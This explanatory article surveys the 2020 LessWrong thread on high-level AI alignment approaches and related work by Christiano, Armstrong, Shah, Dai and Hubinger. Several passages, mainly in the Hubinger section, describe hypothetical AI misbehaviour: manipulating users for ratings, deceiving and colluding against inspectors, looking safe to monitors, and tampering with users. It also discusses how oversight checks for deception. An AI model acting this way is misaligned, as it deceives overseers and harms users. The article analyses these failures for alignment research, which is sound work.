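# "What are the high-level approaches to AI alignment?": G Gordon Worley III's 2020 LessWrong question and its answers

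## The question of June 2020 and the four approaches it settled on

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. It is hard to put what people want into a form a machine can learn from, so developers usually train a system against something they can measure. A system that becomes very good at raising the measure may stop serving the purpose behind it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction. Reported satisfaction is a reasonable proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is much harder to measure, but an agent that strongly optimizes for high ratings might learn to manipulate users into giving them. By 2020 researchers had many proposals for avoiding such problems, but no settled way of classifying those proposals.

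On 16 June 2020, G Gordon Worley III, who writes about alignment, posted a question on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal debate. He asked, "What do you consider to be the high-level approaches to AI alignment?" He was drafting a post that would compare approaches by their false positive risk (the risk that people trust a scheme, try it, and see it fail disastrously), and he had found no agreement on what the approaches were or on the boundaries between them. The question drew three top-level answers. One was Worley's own list, and the other two mostly linked to existing overviews. Nearly all the argument took place in the replies to Worley's list.

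The question left its terms undefined. Worley (2020) defined them two weeks later, on 30 June, in *Comparing AI alignment approaches to minimize false positive risk*. He informally defined alignment as "caring about the same things". To him, a high-level approach is a general direction within which many specific methods are supposed to work, rather than a single worked-out method. He admitted that he had no explicit principle for deciding what counts as high-level, only a sense of which methods are more alike than different.

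His first list had three entries, and he called all of his descriptions "woefully underspecified":

- Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA): build an AI, have it interact with a human, build a new AI from that interaction, and repeat until the AI is good enough or further rounds change nothing.
- Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): build an AI that infers human values from what it observes and then acts on them.
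- "Decision theorized agent": build an AI around a decision theory, meaning a rule for choosing among actions, which leads it to choose in line with human interests.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano developed IDA for tasks that a person can neither perform nor judge unaided. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the amplification step, in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the distillation step, a new model is trained to imitate the answers that Amp(M) produces, so that a single fast model can do what the human and M did together. The new model then replaces M, and the cycle repeats.

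Christiano and colleagues mention asking what the largest risks are in implementing a hundred-page design document. Suppose the document has ten chapters of ten pages each, and the human has time to read one page per question.

In the first round, the model, M₀, is untrained and its answers are noise, so Amp(M₀) is effectively the human alone. The human can still answer questions about single pages, such as what could go wrong with the pump on page 12. Training on many such answers produces M₁, which can answer questions about a single page.

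In the second round, the human answers questions about a chapter. The human splits "What are the largest risks in chapter 2?" into ten subquestions, one for each page. M₁ answers them, and the human weighs the ten answers and writes a single one. Training on many such answers about chapters produces M₂, which answers a question about a chapter without splitting it up.

A human with M₂ can now answer the original question by asking about each of the ten chapters and comparing the replies. Nobody has written down what makes one risk larger than another, but the human applies that standard when combining the answers. The model therefore learns the goal while it learns the skill, which Christiano and colleagues regard as the point of the method. Their actual procedure runs these steps in parallel instead of in separate rounds, and it trains a second model to imitate how the human splits questions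 and combines answers, which saves the human a great deal of work.

Worley's phrase about further rounds changing nothing corresponds to a fixed point in the theory. Hubinger explains that, with unlimited data, model size and training time, the process tends towards this point, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is in effect an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Whether IDA yields an aligned system depends on whether such a tree would give good answers, and on whether the trained model imitates the tree or has picked up some other aim during training.

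The experimental support in 2018 was modest. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned these almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions, but it used about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program split the questions instead of a human, so the results don't show whether people can break up the questions that matter, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

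Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that safety would carry over from one round of IDA to the next. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* he writes each new agent as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the human, and points out that alignment is usually conditional. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Each round gives the agent larger tasks and more options, so checking that it is as safe as the previous agent on the old tasks doesn't show that it is safe on the new ones. One reader replied that Christiano was relying on something easier to learn than human values, a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control, but conceded that this advantage "may well be a mirage".

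### Inverse reinforcement learning and the no-free-lunch result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. IRL instead infers the reward from behaviour. This is attractive for alignment because nobody has to write human values down. However, a person's behaviour depends on how they reason as well as on what they want, and an observer can see neither.

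Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a hand of poker in *Poker example*, crediting the idea to Xavier O'Rourke, and develops it in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*. Alice is playing Bob. Bob has been playing confidently, but only one combination of cards would let him win. Alice may want the money, or she may want to lose and get into Bob's good graces. Suppose that she matches his bet. Several accounts fit:

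- She wants the money and reasons well. The one winning combination is unlikely, so she stays in.
- She wants Bob's goodwill and reasons badly. She takes his confidence as proof that he has the cards, and expects to hand him a bigger pot.
- She wants the money and reasons badly. She thinks Bob has probably won, but cannot bear to abandon what she has already staked.

The choice is the same each time, and an AI that set out to help Alice would need to know which account is true.

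Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a theorem about this kind of ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The person's behaviour is a policy π, a record of what they do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the evidence if p(R) = π.

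For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible, such as the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows π perfectly. The shortfall from a wrong guess can also be very large. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

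Results of this type, known as "no free lunch" theorems, usually stop being a problem once one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. The more surprising part of the paper is that this preference doesn't help here. Some of the shortest explanations of anyone's behaviour are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and merely acts as they do. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values exactly the actions they take. In a third, the person is perfectly anti-rational and dislikes everything they do. A short program can build each of these from π. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives a new one of about the same length, with all the values reversed.

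A sensible explanation has to include many details about human error, such as how much irrelevant numbers shift the price people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it is probably longer than the absurd explanations. This is the least secure step, because they argue it qualitatively and state it as a conjecture, and because length depends on the choice of a "reasonable" programming language.

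Their remedy is to build into the AI what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People already make such assumptions about one another. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong gives the example of clickbait, roughly what a person will click on but would not really want to see. Programmers who label examples of clickbait rely on their own assumptions about other people's preferences, and this mostly works because humans share so many of those assumptions. When a reader suggested simply assuming that people are fairly good at pursuing simple values, Armstrong answered that the AI would then infer the wrong values unless someone had first done the hard work of describing human bias.

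Christiano and colleagues saw the same obstacle and took it as an argument for amplification. To learn goals for tasks beyond human ability, IRL needs a model of what people would prefer if they could think better, but nobody ever observes the true preferences needed to check such a model.

### The dispute over the decision-theory entry

Nobody in the thread defended the "decision theorized agent" as Worley had described it. Richard Ngo suspected that no one was pursuing it. He had the impression that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, saw decision theory as a more fundamental problem in understanding AI, with no direct link to human interests.

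Ben Pace objected that every agent has a decision theory, including agents trained by reinforcement learning, so having one cannot set an approach apart. He said that if Worley meant to describe MIRI's work, he should call it getting less confused about the basic concepts of agency, in order to build something later by means still unknown. "Right now it's not engineering, it's science," he wrote. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed with both of them. He said the institute studied decision theory to become less confused about reasoning and had no plan to install a finished theory in a machine.

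*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of this research, illustrates the confusion with a puzzle. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

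Suppose such a proof exists. The agent finds it and takes the five, which makes "the agent takes the ten" false. A false statement implies anything, so it is true that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing. The claim would therefore be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove that a claim would be true if it were provable, one can prove the claim itself. So the proof exists, and an agent with enough time to search will find it and take the five dollars.

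The puzzle is about what it means for an agent to consider an action it will not take. It doesn't involve human values, and a researcher could solve it without making any AI care about people, which supports Ngo's reading.

Worley accepted that nobody was actively pursuing his third entry. He said he had wanted to point to something naturally and historically related to "seed AI", a term he considered outdated. Pace was unsure what he meant. Pace understood seed AI as the first case in a recursive process of self-improvement, which also described iterated amplification and many of the proposals in Hubinger's overview.

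Pace was right about the term, but IDA does differ from the design Worley had in mind. IDA puts a human into every round, while Worley's design gets the starting conditions right and then relies on them. His follow-up post describes it in much the same way, as aiming at a small target many steps ahead. He lacked a name for this idea that didn't also cover the other approaches.

### The revised list

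After reading the replies, Worley kept IDA, renamed IRL "ambitious value learning" (AVL) and the decision-theory entry "embedded agency", and added brain emulation as a fourth entry.

The first change replaced a technique, IRL, with a goal, AVL. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes AVL as learning an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes, from human behaviour. The function must be good enough that an AI maximising it could make the world better for people than they could have done themselves. Much work on IRL aims only at imitation, which at best matches human performance. Worley's follow-up accordingly classes existing IRL systems as "narrow or non-ambitious value learners". It also widens the evidence to include brain scans and people's own reports. Even with this added evidence, AVL still needs normative assumptions.

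Shah thinks that AVL, even if it worked, would only define the behaviour we want. He allows it unlimited computing power and data, including what a person would do in any simulated environment, complete with false memories of the life that led there. Wei Dai objected that someone who had lived a different life would be a different person with different values, so the experiment could not recover one consistent set. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now and keeping their real memories, but conceded that their values might still be underdetermined from that point on. He expected to argue that AVL was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

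"Embedded agency" replaced a proposed design with a field of study. Demski and Garrabrant explain the field through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, acting on it through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and smaller than it, so she cannot model it in full detail. She can change herself, perhaps for the worse, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Any real AI is in Emmy's position, but existing theories of rational choice mostly describe Alexei.

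The new name addressed the complaint that Worley had misdescribed MIRI's research, but it fits awkwardly in a list of ways to build aligned AI. Demski and Garrabrant divide the field into four connected problems, and decision theory is only one. The others are how an agent can model a world larger than itself, trust a more intelligent successor, and keep its own parts from working against the whole. Value learning is part of the successor problem, because the successor has to learn the goals of a less capable and inconsistent predecessor, so one entry on Worley's list contained part of another. By 30 June he had changed the label again, to normative embedded agency (NEA), meaning an AI whose decision-making norms align its decisions with humanity's interests. This was very nearly the original entry under a new name, and he called it "a bit of a straw category that no one is likely to try".

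Worley added an entry on brain emulation after Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI and neuroscience, pointed to the appendix of his own article *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures*. The appendix lists possible paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability. Two of them are whole-brain emulation and understanding the brain's algorithms and copying them, either for intelligence alone or for emotions too. Worley's entry covered AI that "emulates how humans brains work" as well as AI bootstrapped from emulated brains.

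*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines a whole-brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long periods. This requires great fidelity to the original, whereas copying the brain's algorithms does not, as Byrnes explains in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. After decades of work, neuroscientists still cannot fully explain a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes therefore expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone can upload a mind.

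Byrnes's appendix lists ways to reach AGI, whereas Worley had asked for ways to align it. A faithful emulation of a decent person might have that person's values, but an AI that copied only the brain's machinery for learning and prediction would still need to get values from somewhere. Byrnes adds in the article itself that human goals shift as people learn and reflect, and that an AI built on the same algorithms would have the same problem. Critics of research on faithful emulation argue that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Worley did not discuss any of this in June 2020. He said he left brain emulation out of his comparison because he had not thought about it enough.

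## The overviews and distinctions that respondents offered

Issa Rice, who posts as riceissa, answered with five links. Two led to overviews by Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the writer of a weekly newsletter on alignment. The others led to a set of "success stories" by Wei Dai, a 2018 post by Jan Leike of the AI lab DeepMind that includes a list of research agendas, and, on the website AI Watch, Rice's own attempt at such a list, an attempt that "never got far". Worley replied that he had been unsure what people usually called the different methods, and that Rice's names captured them better than his own.

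### Dividing by problem

Rice linked one of Shah's talks without giving its title. Shah's *What's been happening in AI alignment?* (2020) is a comparable talk and may be the same one. Its transcript appeared on 29 July 2020, six weeks after Worley's question. In the talk, Shah sorts most of the field by the problem each piece of research addresses.

After brief remarks on the risks of AI and on MIRI's embedded agency research, he turns to specification, or outer alignment. Developers build AI systems as if they had a flawless description of the right behaviour in every situation, which they never have. The main remedy is value learning, in which the system learns from people what it should do. One version is the assistance game, in which a human knows the goal but cannot state it, and the machine has to infer it and help. If the human reaches for the off switch, the machine treats this as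 evidence that it has been helping badly, and allows the shutdown. Such games take a huge amount of computation to solve. They also require a good model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, which is the difficulty behind Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Another version, which Shah calls intent alignment or corrigibility, gives the system a motivation to be helpful and lets it work out the details, as a good personal assistant would.

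A system that learns from human judgement is also limited by it. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it played a crucial move that no human would have played. AlphaGo could find that move because the rules of Go determine who wins. If people had been scoring each move, they would probably have given that one a low score. Shah therefore treats supervision beyond human ability as a further problem, and suggests training a system to approximate what a person would conclude after, say, a thousand years of thought. Techniques for this include iterated amplification, debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people judge a more capable AI.

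Supervisors can also fail because they don't know how the AI reached its answer. Suppose someone asks an AI for a new novel, and it stitches one together from five books in a library. The novel reads well, and the supervisor would have to search the whole library to catch the plagiarism. A supervisor who knew everything the AI knew would catch it at once.

Inner alignment concerns what training produces. Shah imagines searching through Python programs for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. The search may find a program that itself searches through possible moves. Training a neural network is also a search, so it might produce a system with its own objective. That objective would lead to good results in training but could differ from the intended one in other situations. A tic-tac-toe player that kept looking for three in a row would lose at Connect Four. The main remedy is adversarial training,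 in which another AI, or a team of people and AIs, looks for situations where the system misbehaves so that developers can penalise it.

Under Shah's last heading, preventing catastrophe, researchers leave it to others to make AI useful. They may penalise the AI for large effects on the world, restrict it to answering questions, or cut it off from outside contact while it runs.

Shah leaves interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) out of these headings because it helps with nearly all of them, and he is unsure where safe exploration belongs. The larger difference from Worley's list is that approaches under different headings can be combined. Worley lists IRL and IDA as alternatives, but under Shah's headings IRL addresses specification and IDA addresses supervision, so a developer could use both in one system.

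Shah had divided the field differently in the Future of Life Institute's April 2019 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, which Rice linked. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked him to start with organisations, but these turned out to be poor categories. Shah mostly disagreed with the usual picture of CHAI, where he worked. At DeepMind, Leike was working on learning what people want, while Victoria Krakovna was trying to limit an AI's side effects. The Future of Humanity Institute had "no coherent direction".

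Shah soon replaced CHAI with a broader category, getting AI systems to do what we want, which took in people at several organisations. Besides this and MIRI's work on understanding intelligence, he listed:

- Amplification and debate.
- Limiting the AI so that it cannot cause a catastrophe.
- Robustness, or making rare failures rarer. An AI that does what people want 99.9% of the time still goes wrong a thousand times in a million decisions.
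- Interpretability.
- Comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's prediction that AI will develop as many narrow systems instead of one general agent. If he is right, different safety research is needed.
- Ambitious value learning.

Amplification had its own heading in 2019 because its researchers were trying to solve the whole problem and assumed much better machine learning than existed, while most work on getting AI to do what we want aimed at smaller steps with existing systems. In the later talk, Shah presented amplification as a way around one weakness of value learning. The technique had not changed, but he was now sorting by problem instead of by research programme.

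Rice recommended Leike's post for the agendas in its outlook section, but the post is mainly about its own agenda. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the post, proposes learning a reward function from interaction with the user and then training an agent on it by reinforcement learning. The paper calls this a "high-level research direction", which is close to Worley's definition of an approach, yet his list has no obvious place for it. Reward modeling resembles IRL in that a machine infers the reward, but it can use feedback that people give on purpose, such as a choice between two pieces of behaviour. It also doesn't require the complete account of human values that ambitious value learning aims for.

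### Dividing by the outcome researchers want

Dai had noticed that researchers who all said they wanted "safe and efficient" AI often meant different things. He proposed asking them for a success story, a scenario in which their work contributes to a good outcome, and described five that he had come across:

- **Sovereign Singleton:** an AI far more intelligent than people takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
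- **Pivotal Tool:** an AI performs one limited but decisive act, then stops and waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible Contender:** an AI with no long-term aims of its own serves the short-term wishes of a person or group, and competes successfully with other AIs, including unaligned ones.
- **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver:** the major powers agree to hold back advanced AI while safety researchers work. In the meantime, people use safer, more limited systems for things like curing diseases.
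- **Research Assistant:** a project that is ahead of its competitors builds AIs to help with its research, extends its lead, and goes on to one of the other stories.

Dai's table compares the stories on seven points. The first three are the AI's autonomy, the difficulty of the safety problems, and how far success depends on the humans involved being safe themselves. The next two are how large a lead in capability the AI needs and whether the story can still work if safety measures make the AI less capable. The last two are whether the story assumes strong global coordination and whether it assumes that only a few people have access to the AI.

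The ratings, some of which are Dai's own estimates, show trade-offs between the approaches. The Sovereign Singleton has the hardest safety problems but relies least on the humans being safe. The Pivotal Tool is easier to make safe but relies heavily on their being safe, presumably because somebody has to choose the decisive act. The Corrigible Contender needs no lead over other AIs, but it can't give up capability for safety because it has to keep pace with AIs whose developers didn't. Only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes strong global coordination.

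One reader thought alignment research was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Another participant partly agreed, but said that work on safe oracles (AIs that only answer questions) seemed aimed mainly at the Pivotal Tool.

One method can serve several stories, so the stories don't replace Worley's approaches. Amplification, for example, might produce a Corrigible Contender or a Research Assistant. But the stories matter to anyone comparing approaches by their risk of failure, because what counts as failure depends on the story. A Pivotal Tool that performs its task and stops has succeeded, even if nobody has fully taught it human values.

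### Complete proposals and four tests

Hubinger dated his overview 29 May 2020, less than three weeks before Worley's question. He considers only ways of building advanced AI by machine learning, and leaves out attempts to find a fundamentally different and safer foundation. Most of his proposals combine a method of training with a check for hidden or dangerous aims:

1. **Reinforcement learning with transparency tools:** train an agent where honesty and cooperation pay, then inspect it for deception.
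2. **Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight:** IDA with repeated inspections.
3. **Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training:** IDA in which the model also trains to lower the inspector's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.
4. **Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training:** train the model to win the approval of a human assisted by a model, instead of imitating their answers.
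5. **Microscope AI:** train a model only to predict, study what it has learned, and let people act on the knowledge.
6. **STEM AI:** train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it has no need to model people.
7. **Narrow reward modeling with transparency tools:** learn a reward from human feedback for one particular problem or domain.
8. **Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training.**
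9. **Debate with transparency tools.**
10. **Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective, plus relaxed adversarial training.**
11. **Amplification alongside reinforcement learning, plus relaxed adversarial training.**

Hubinger evaluates each proposal on four criteria, two for alignment and two for competitiveness. He includes competitiveness because doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't reduce the danger from AI that other people build. The second proposal on his list trains a model M by IDA. Whenever the target of imitation changes, a human assisted by the earlier model inspects M for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour.

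*Outer alignment* concerns whether people would like a model that actually pursued the training objective. Here that depends on HCH, the enormous tree of humans consulting other humans that the process approaches in theory. Hubinger hopes that people can control what the humans in the tree do, and so ensure that all the tree's power to pursue goals comes from those humans. The humans might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

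*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training will produce a model that tries to achieve the objective. This proposal relies on the inspections to check this, and they have to be frequent because a model that has become deceptive may start hiding the evidence. Hubinger suggests that myopia might be easier to check for than deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without considering the answer's consequences, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain.

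The inspector is always at least as capable as the target that M learns to imitate, but M can become more capable than its target, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. A reader of the forum version worried that M might realise that its goals differ from the human's and hide this. The earlier model, on examining M, might then realise the same about itself and join the deception. Hubinger agreed that this could be hard to catch, and again suggested myopia as a possible solution.

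*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. Hubinger thinks imitation of human language could be efficient enough for intellectual work such as general decision-making, though probably not for fine motor control. The proposal could still fail this test if training doesn't naturally produce models transparent enough to pass the inspections. Passing this test could also make the previous one harder to pass. Hubinger says that M must find a more compact way of doing its target's work if training is to be competitive, and this could make M too capable for its inspector to oversee.

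*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. This depends on HCH, whose tree should be able to solve any hard task that trained people can break into easier ones. The proposal fails on any task that needs a flash of insight no division of labour can reproduce.

Some readers doubted that competitiveness needed two tests, since longer training generally improves performance. Others answered that most methods eventually stop improving with more training, and that a developer pays for training only once, while weak performance remains a problem for as long as the system is in use.

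Worley objected that the overview analyses proposals without grouping them. This is fair, and Hubinger says he chose their order only to make them easier to explain. But the proposals aren't hard to group. Five of the eleven use amplification. Debate and recursive reward modeling are close relatives, because they too use AI to help people supervise AI. The other four are ordinary reinforcement learning, narrow reward modeling, Microscope AI and STEM AI. One could equally group all eleven by their checks, in which case five rely on transparency tools, five on relaxed adversarial training and one on intermittent oversight.

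However, grouping can hide differences between proposals. Worley's list would put the second, third and fourth proposals all under IDA, although Hubinger expects them to go wrong in different ways. Intermittent oversight may have to catch deception after it has begun. Relaxed adversarial training could prevent deception, but might instead teach the model to look safe to its inspector. The approval-based version leads to a tree of humans alternating with approval-seeking models, rather than to HCH, and those models may learn to offer convincing but wrong ideas. These differences bear directly on what Worley wanted to know, which is how likely people are to trust a scheme that then fails.

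### Properties that cut across the lists

Rob Bensinger suggested three distinctions instead of another list. They were whether an approach requires the AI to model humans, how well people understand the AI's workings, and whether the AI carries out bounded tasks or optimizes in an open-ended way.

Amplification requires a model of humans because it trains the AI to imitate a person's answers. STEM AI is an attempt to avoid such a model. Hubinger argues that an AI with no detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. But such an AI couldn't help with alignment research, and its discoveries might make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

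In the podcast, Shah described MIRI's researchers as believing that people will need something close to proof before they rely on a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and that experiments on existing systems can't provide it. They therefore want a theory of intelligence first. Hubinger's proposals, by contrast, mostly start with a network whose workings nobody designed, and depend on tools for inspecting it.

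Dai's Pivotal Tool and Sovereign Singleton are clear examples of bounded and open-ended AI, respectively. In the podcast, Shah argued for bounded AI on the grounds that very few ways of behaving are what people want, while a great many merely avoid disaster, so one that avoids disaster should be easier to find. Keeping an AI bounded may still be difficult. Hubinger points out that a STEM AI that never considered anything outside its field could create another model that did.

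Bensinger's questions can separate approaches that another scheme groups together, but they aren't a method for building anything. The table below applies each scheme to two of Hubinger's proposals. Most of the placements are inferences from the definitions, since the other schemes' creators generally didn't classify these proposals.

| Scheme | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | STEM AI |
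|---|---|---|
| Worley's revised list | IDA | No entry |
| Shah's talk, by problem | Supervision beyond human ability | Preventing catastrophe |
| Shah's podcast, by approach | Amplification and debate | Limiting the AI |
| Dai's success stories | Corrigible Contender or Research Assistant | Pivotal Tool or Interim Quality-of-Life Improver |
| Hubinger's overview | One of five proposals that use amplification | A proposal of its own |
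| Bensinger: does it model humans? | Yes | No |
| Bensinger: do people understand its workings? | Partly, through inspections | Partly, through transparency tools |
| Bensinger: bounded or open-ended? | Depends on the questions people give it | Bounded |

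## How Worley ranked the approaches by the risk of false confidence

Worley wanted a list of approaches so that he could apply a method he had already developed. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) distinguishes two mistakes researchers can make about an alignment scheme: rejecting one that would have worked (a false negative) and trusting one that won't (a false positive). Worley expected AGI to bring either enormous benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. A false negative would therefore cause some delay, while a false positive could lead to catastrophe. In the August 2019 revision, he concludes that researchers should, other things being equal, accept more false negatives in return for fewer false positives.

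Two ways to reduce the risk of false confidence are to try fewer of the ideas that seem doubtful and to make a scheme depend on fewer assumptions, since any of them could be wrong. But some assumptions can't be avoided or checked, because all reasoning has to start somewhere. For these, Worley compares how much harm each candidate would cause if it were false, and picks the least dangerous.

His first example concerns moral facts, or truths about what people ought to do. An AI that serves many people needs a standard for settling conflicts between their wishes. Its designers could assume that moral facts exist (realism), that they don't (anti-realism), or that nobody knows (skepticism). Worley imagines a world of two people. Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Giving Alice the cake and Bob the pie would suit them both. But if the AI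 mistakes the Golden Rule for a moral fact, it will deny Alice cake because she doesn't want others to eat it, and deny Bob pie for the same reason.

Worley thinks the opposite mistake does less harm. If the Golden Rule is a moral fact and the AI doesn't believe in moral facts, it can still notice that Alice and Bob both value fairness and adopt fairness as its standard. It will sometimes break the Golden Rule, but it has some chance of staying close to it, because moral facts would have influenced what people value. A skeptical AI could start from fairness and change its standard as it learned more. Worley therefore ranks skepticism safest and realism riskiest, though he accepts that skepticism may be a slower route to aligned AI.

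His second example is whether to assume that AGI will have a mind. Worley rejects the assumption that it won't, although this looks safer because methods that work on an AI's program or behaviour don't require a mind. His reason is Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a measure to drift away from its target when someone optimizes for it. In colonial Hanoi, for instance, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour also optimizes a measure, which is how well its model fits what it has seen. Worley concludes that such methods will reliably produce AI that diverges from human values, and that researchers should accept the greater false positive risk of methods that engage with the AI's mind.

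### An objection about the cost of waiting

The size of the catastrophe matters when the alternative to a project is never building AGI, although one reader of the paper objected that it doesn't affect which research is worth pursuing. Suppose a good outcome has value G, a catastrophe has value −L, and a project's AI would be safe with probability p. Building the AI then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. If never building AGI has a value of zero, the project is worthwhile only if p exceeds L/(G + L), which is close to 1 when L is much larger than G.

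But Worley assumes in the paper that somebody will build AGI eventually. If the AI that others would build is safe with probability q, holding back has an expected value of qG − (1 − q)L. The project is then better whenever p is greater than q, however large L is. The reader's example was a project with a 1% chance of producing safe AI within ten years, a 1% chance of producing unsafe AI, and a 98% chance of producing nothing. That project is good if later AI would probably be unsafe, and bad if it would probably be safe.

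Worley replied that he wasn't sure whether the reader disagreed with him. He took the comment to be mostly about how much researchers could still learn before they had to trade one kind of error for the other, and said they should usually reason as if they had already reached that point. He didn't answer the objection, which implies that refusing to try a risky approach isn't always the cautious choice. Still, if two approaches are equally likely to produce AGI, the one less likely to fail is better.

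### The three comparisons

Worley's follow-up post of June 2020 applied the method to IDA, AVL and NEA, but not to brain emulation. He counted debate as a form of IDA. He didn't estimate any probabilities. Instead, he looked for cases in which one approach had all the risks of another and some of its own, which would settle their order without numbers. He first listed how each might fail:

- **IDA:** People may not push the combined human-AI system hard enough towards alignment after distillation, or may lack enough control over it during amplification. Competing incentives may also lead them to prefer a less aligned AI.
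- **AVL:** There may be no rule for inferring values that works for every human. Behaviour, brain scans and people's own reports may not contain enough information. The AI may also fit its data too closely and misjudge what people would care about in new situations.
- **NEA:** A decision theory that makes an AI share human concerns may not exist, or researchers may fail to find it. They may believe wrongly that they have found it. They may also be unable to check their progress along the way.

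Some of these are false positives only if nobody notices the problem. If researchers know that they have no suitable decision theory, they won't build the AI, and they lose only an opportunity. The false positive risk of an approach therefore depends on both how likely the approach is to fail and how likely people are to catch the failure in time.

Worley then argued for each pair separately:

1. **AVL is safer than IDA.** IDA also requires an AI to infer what humans care about by observing them, so it has the same risks as AVL. It adds the risk that the AI will come to optimize for other things as repeated rounds make it more capable.
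2. **IDA is safer than NEA.** IDA moves in small steps, and people can stop and check before the AI becomes too powerful to control. NEA may offer no such opportunities, so its designers have to predict a longer chain of events correctly in advance.
3. **AVL is safer than NEA.** AVL needs a rule only for learning values, while NEA needs rules for every kind of decision, including how to learn values. That means a larger program with more places for something to go wrong.

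The last result follows from the other two. Worley argued for it separately to check that his reasoning wasn't circular. But this argument compares part of one AI with the whole of another. An AI that has learned human values still has to choose actions, so it needs rules for decisions too, as Ben Pace had pointed out about agents in general. NEA's last place depends mainly on the lack of opportunities to check it.

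### Whether IDA has every risk of AVL

If everything that makes AVL fail also makes IDA fail, IDA is at least as likely to fail as AVL. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inferring human values fails with probability 0.2 and that iteration adds an independent risk of 0.1. AVL then fails with probability 0.2, and IDA with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. But if IDA needs only an easier kind of inference, which fails with probability 0.1, its total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, which is lower than AVL's. With the other figures unchanged, IDA is safer whenever the easier inference fails less than about 11% of the time.

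Paul Christiano's aim for IDA suggests it does need less. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, quotes his definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such an AI can misunderstand the person's wishes and still ask questions or accept correction.

When IDA works by imitation, it also avoids the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a model can imitate a person's answers without separating the person's values from their mistakes. The model copies the mistakes too, and amplification could compound them, but this is a different risk from inferring the wrong values. IDA and AVL share some risks, but Worley hasn't shown that IDA has all of AVL's.

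His premise has some merit. In an earlier debate about IDA, one critic argued that a final AI aligned with a person must contain that person's values, at least implicitly, and so must the model at every earlier round. The reply was that Christiano didn't expect his scheme to work that way. Another critic doubted that an AI could safely learn even to be helpful and correctable. If people teach it through large pieces of work, the material may manipulate them, and the AI will learn from their corrupted judgement. If they see only small pieces, they may not be able to teach it everything it needs.

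A participant in a later forum discussion thought value learning was more exposed than IDA to a hidden agent that sits inside an AI and predicts well until it has a chance to do harm. Under IDA, developers can partly defend against this by making the system consult the user whenever its leading hypotheses strongly disagree. In value learning, the AI might tamper with the user whose values it is supposed to learn.

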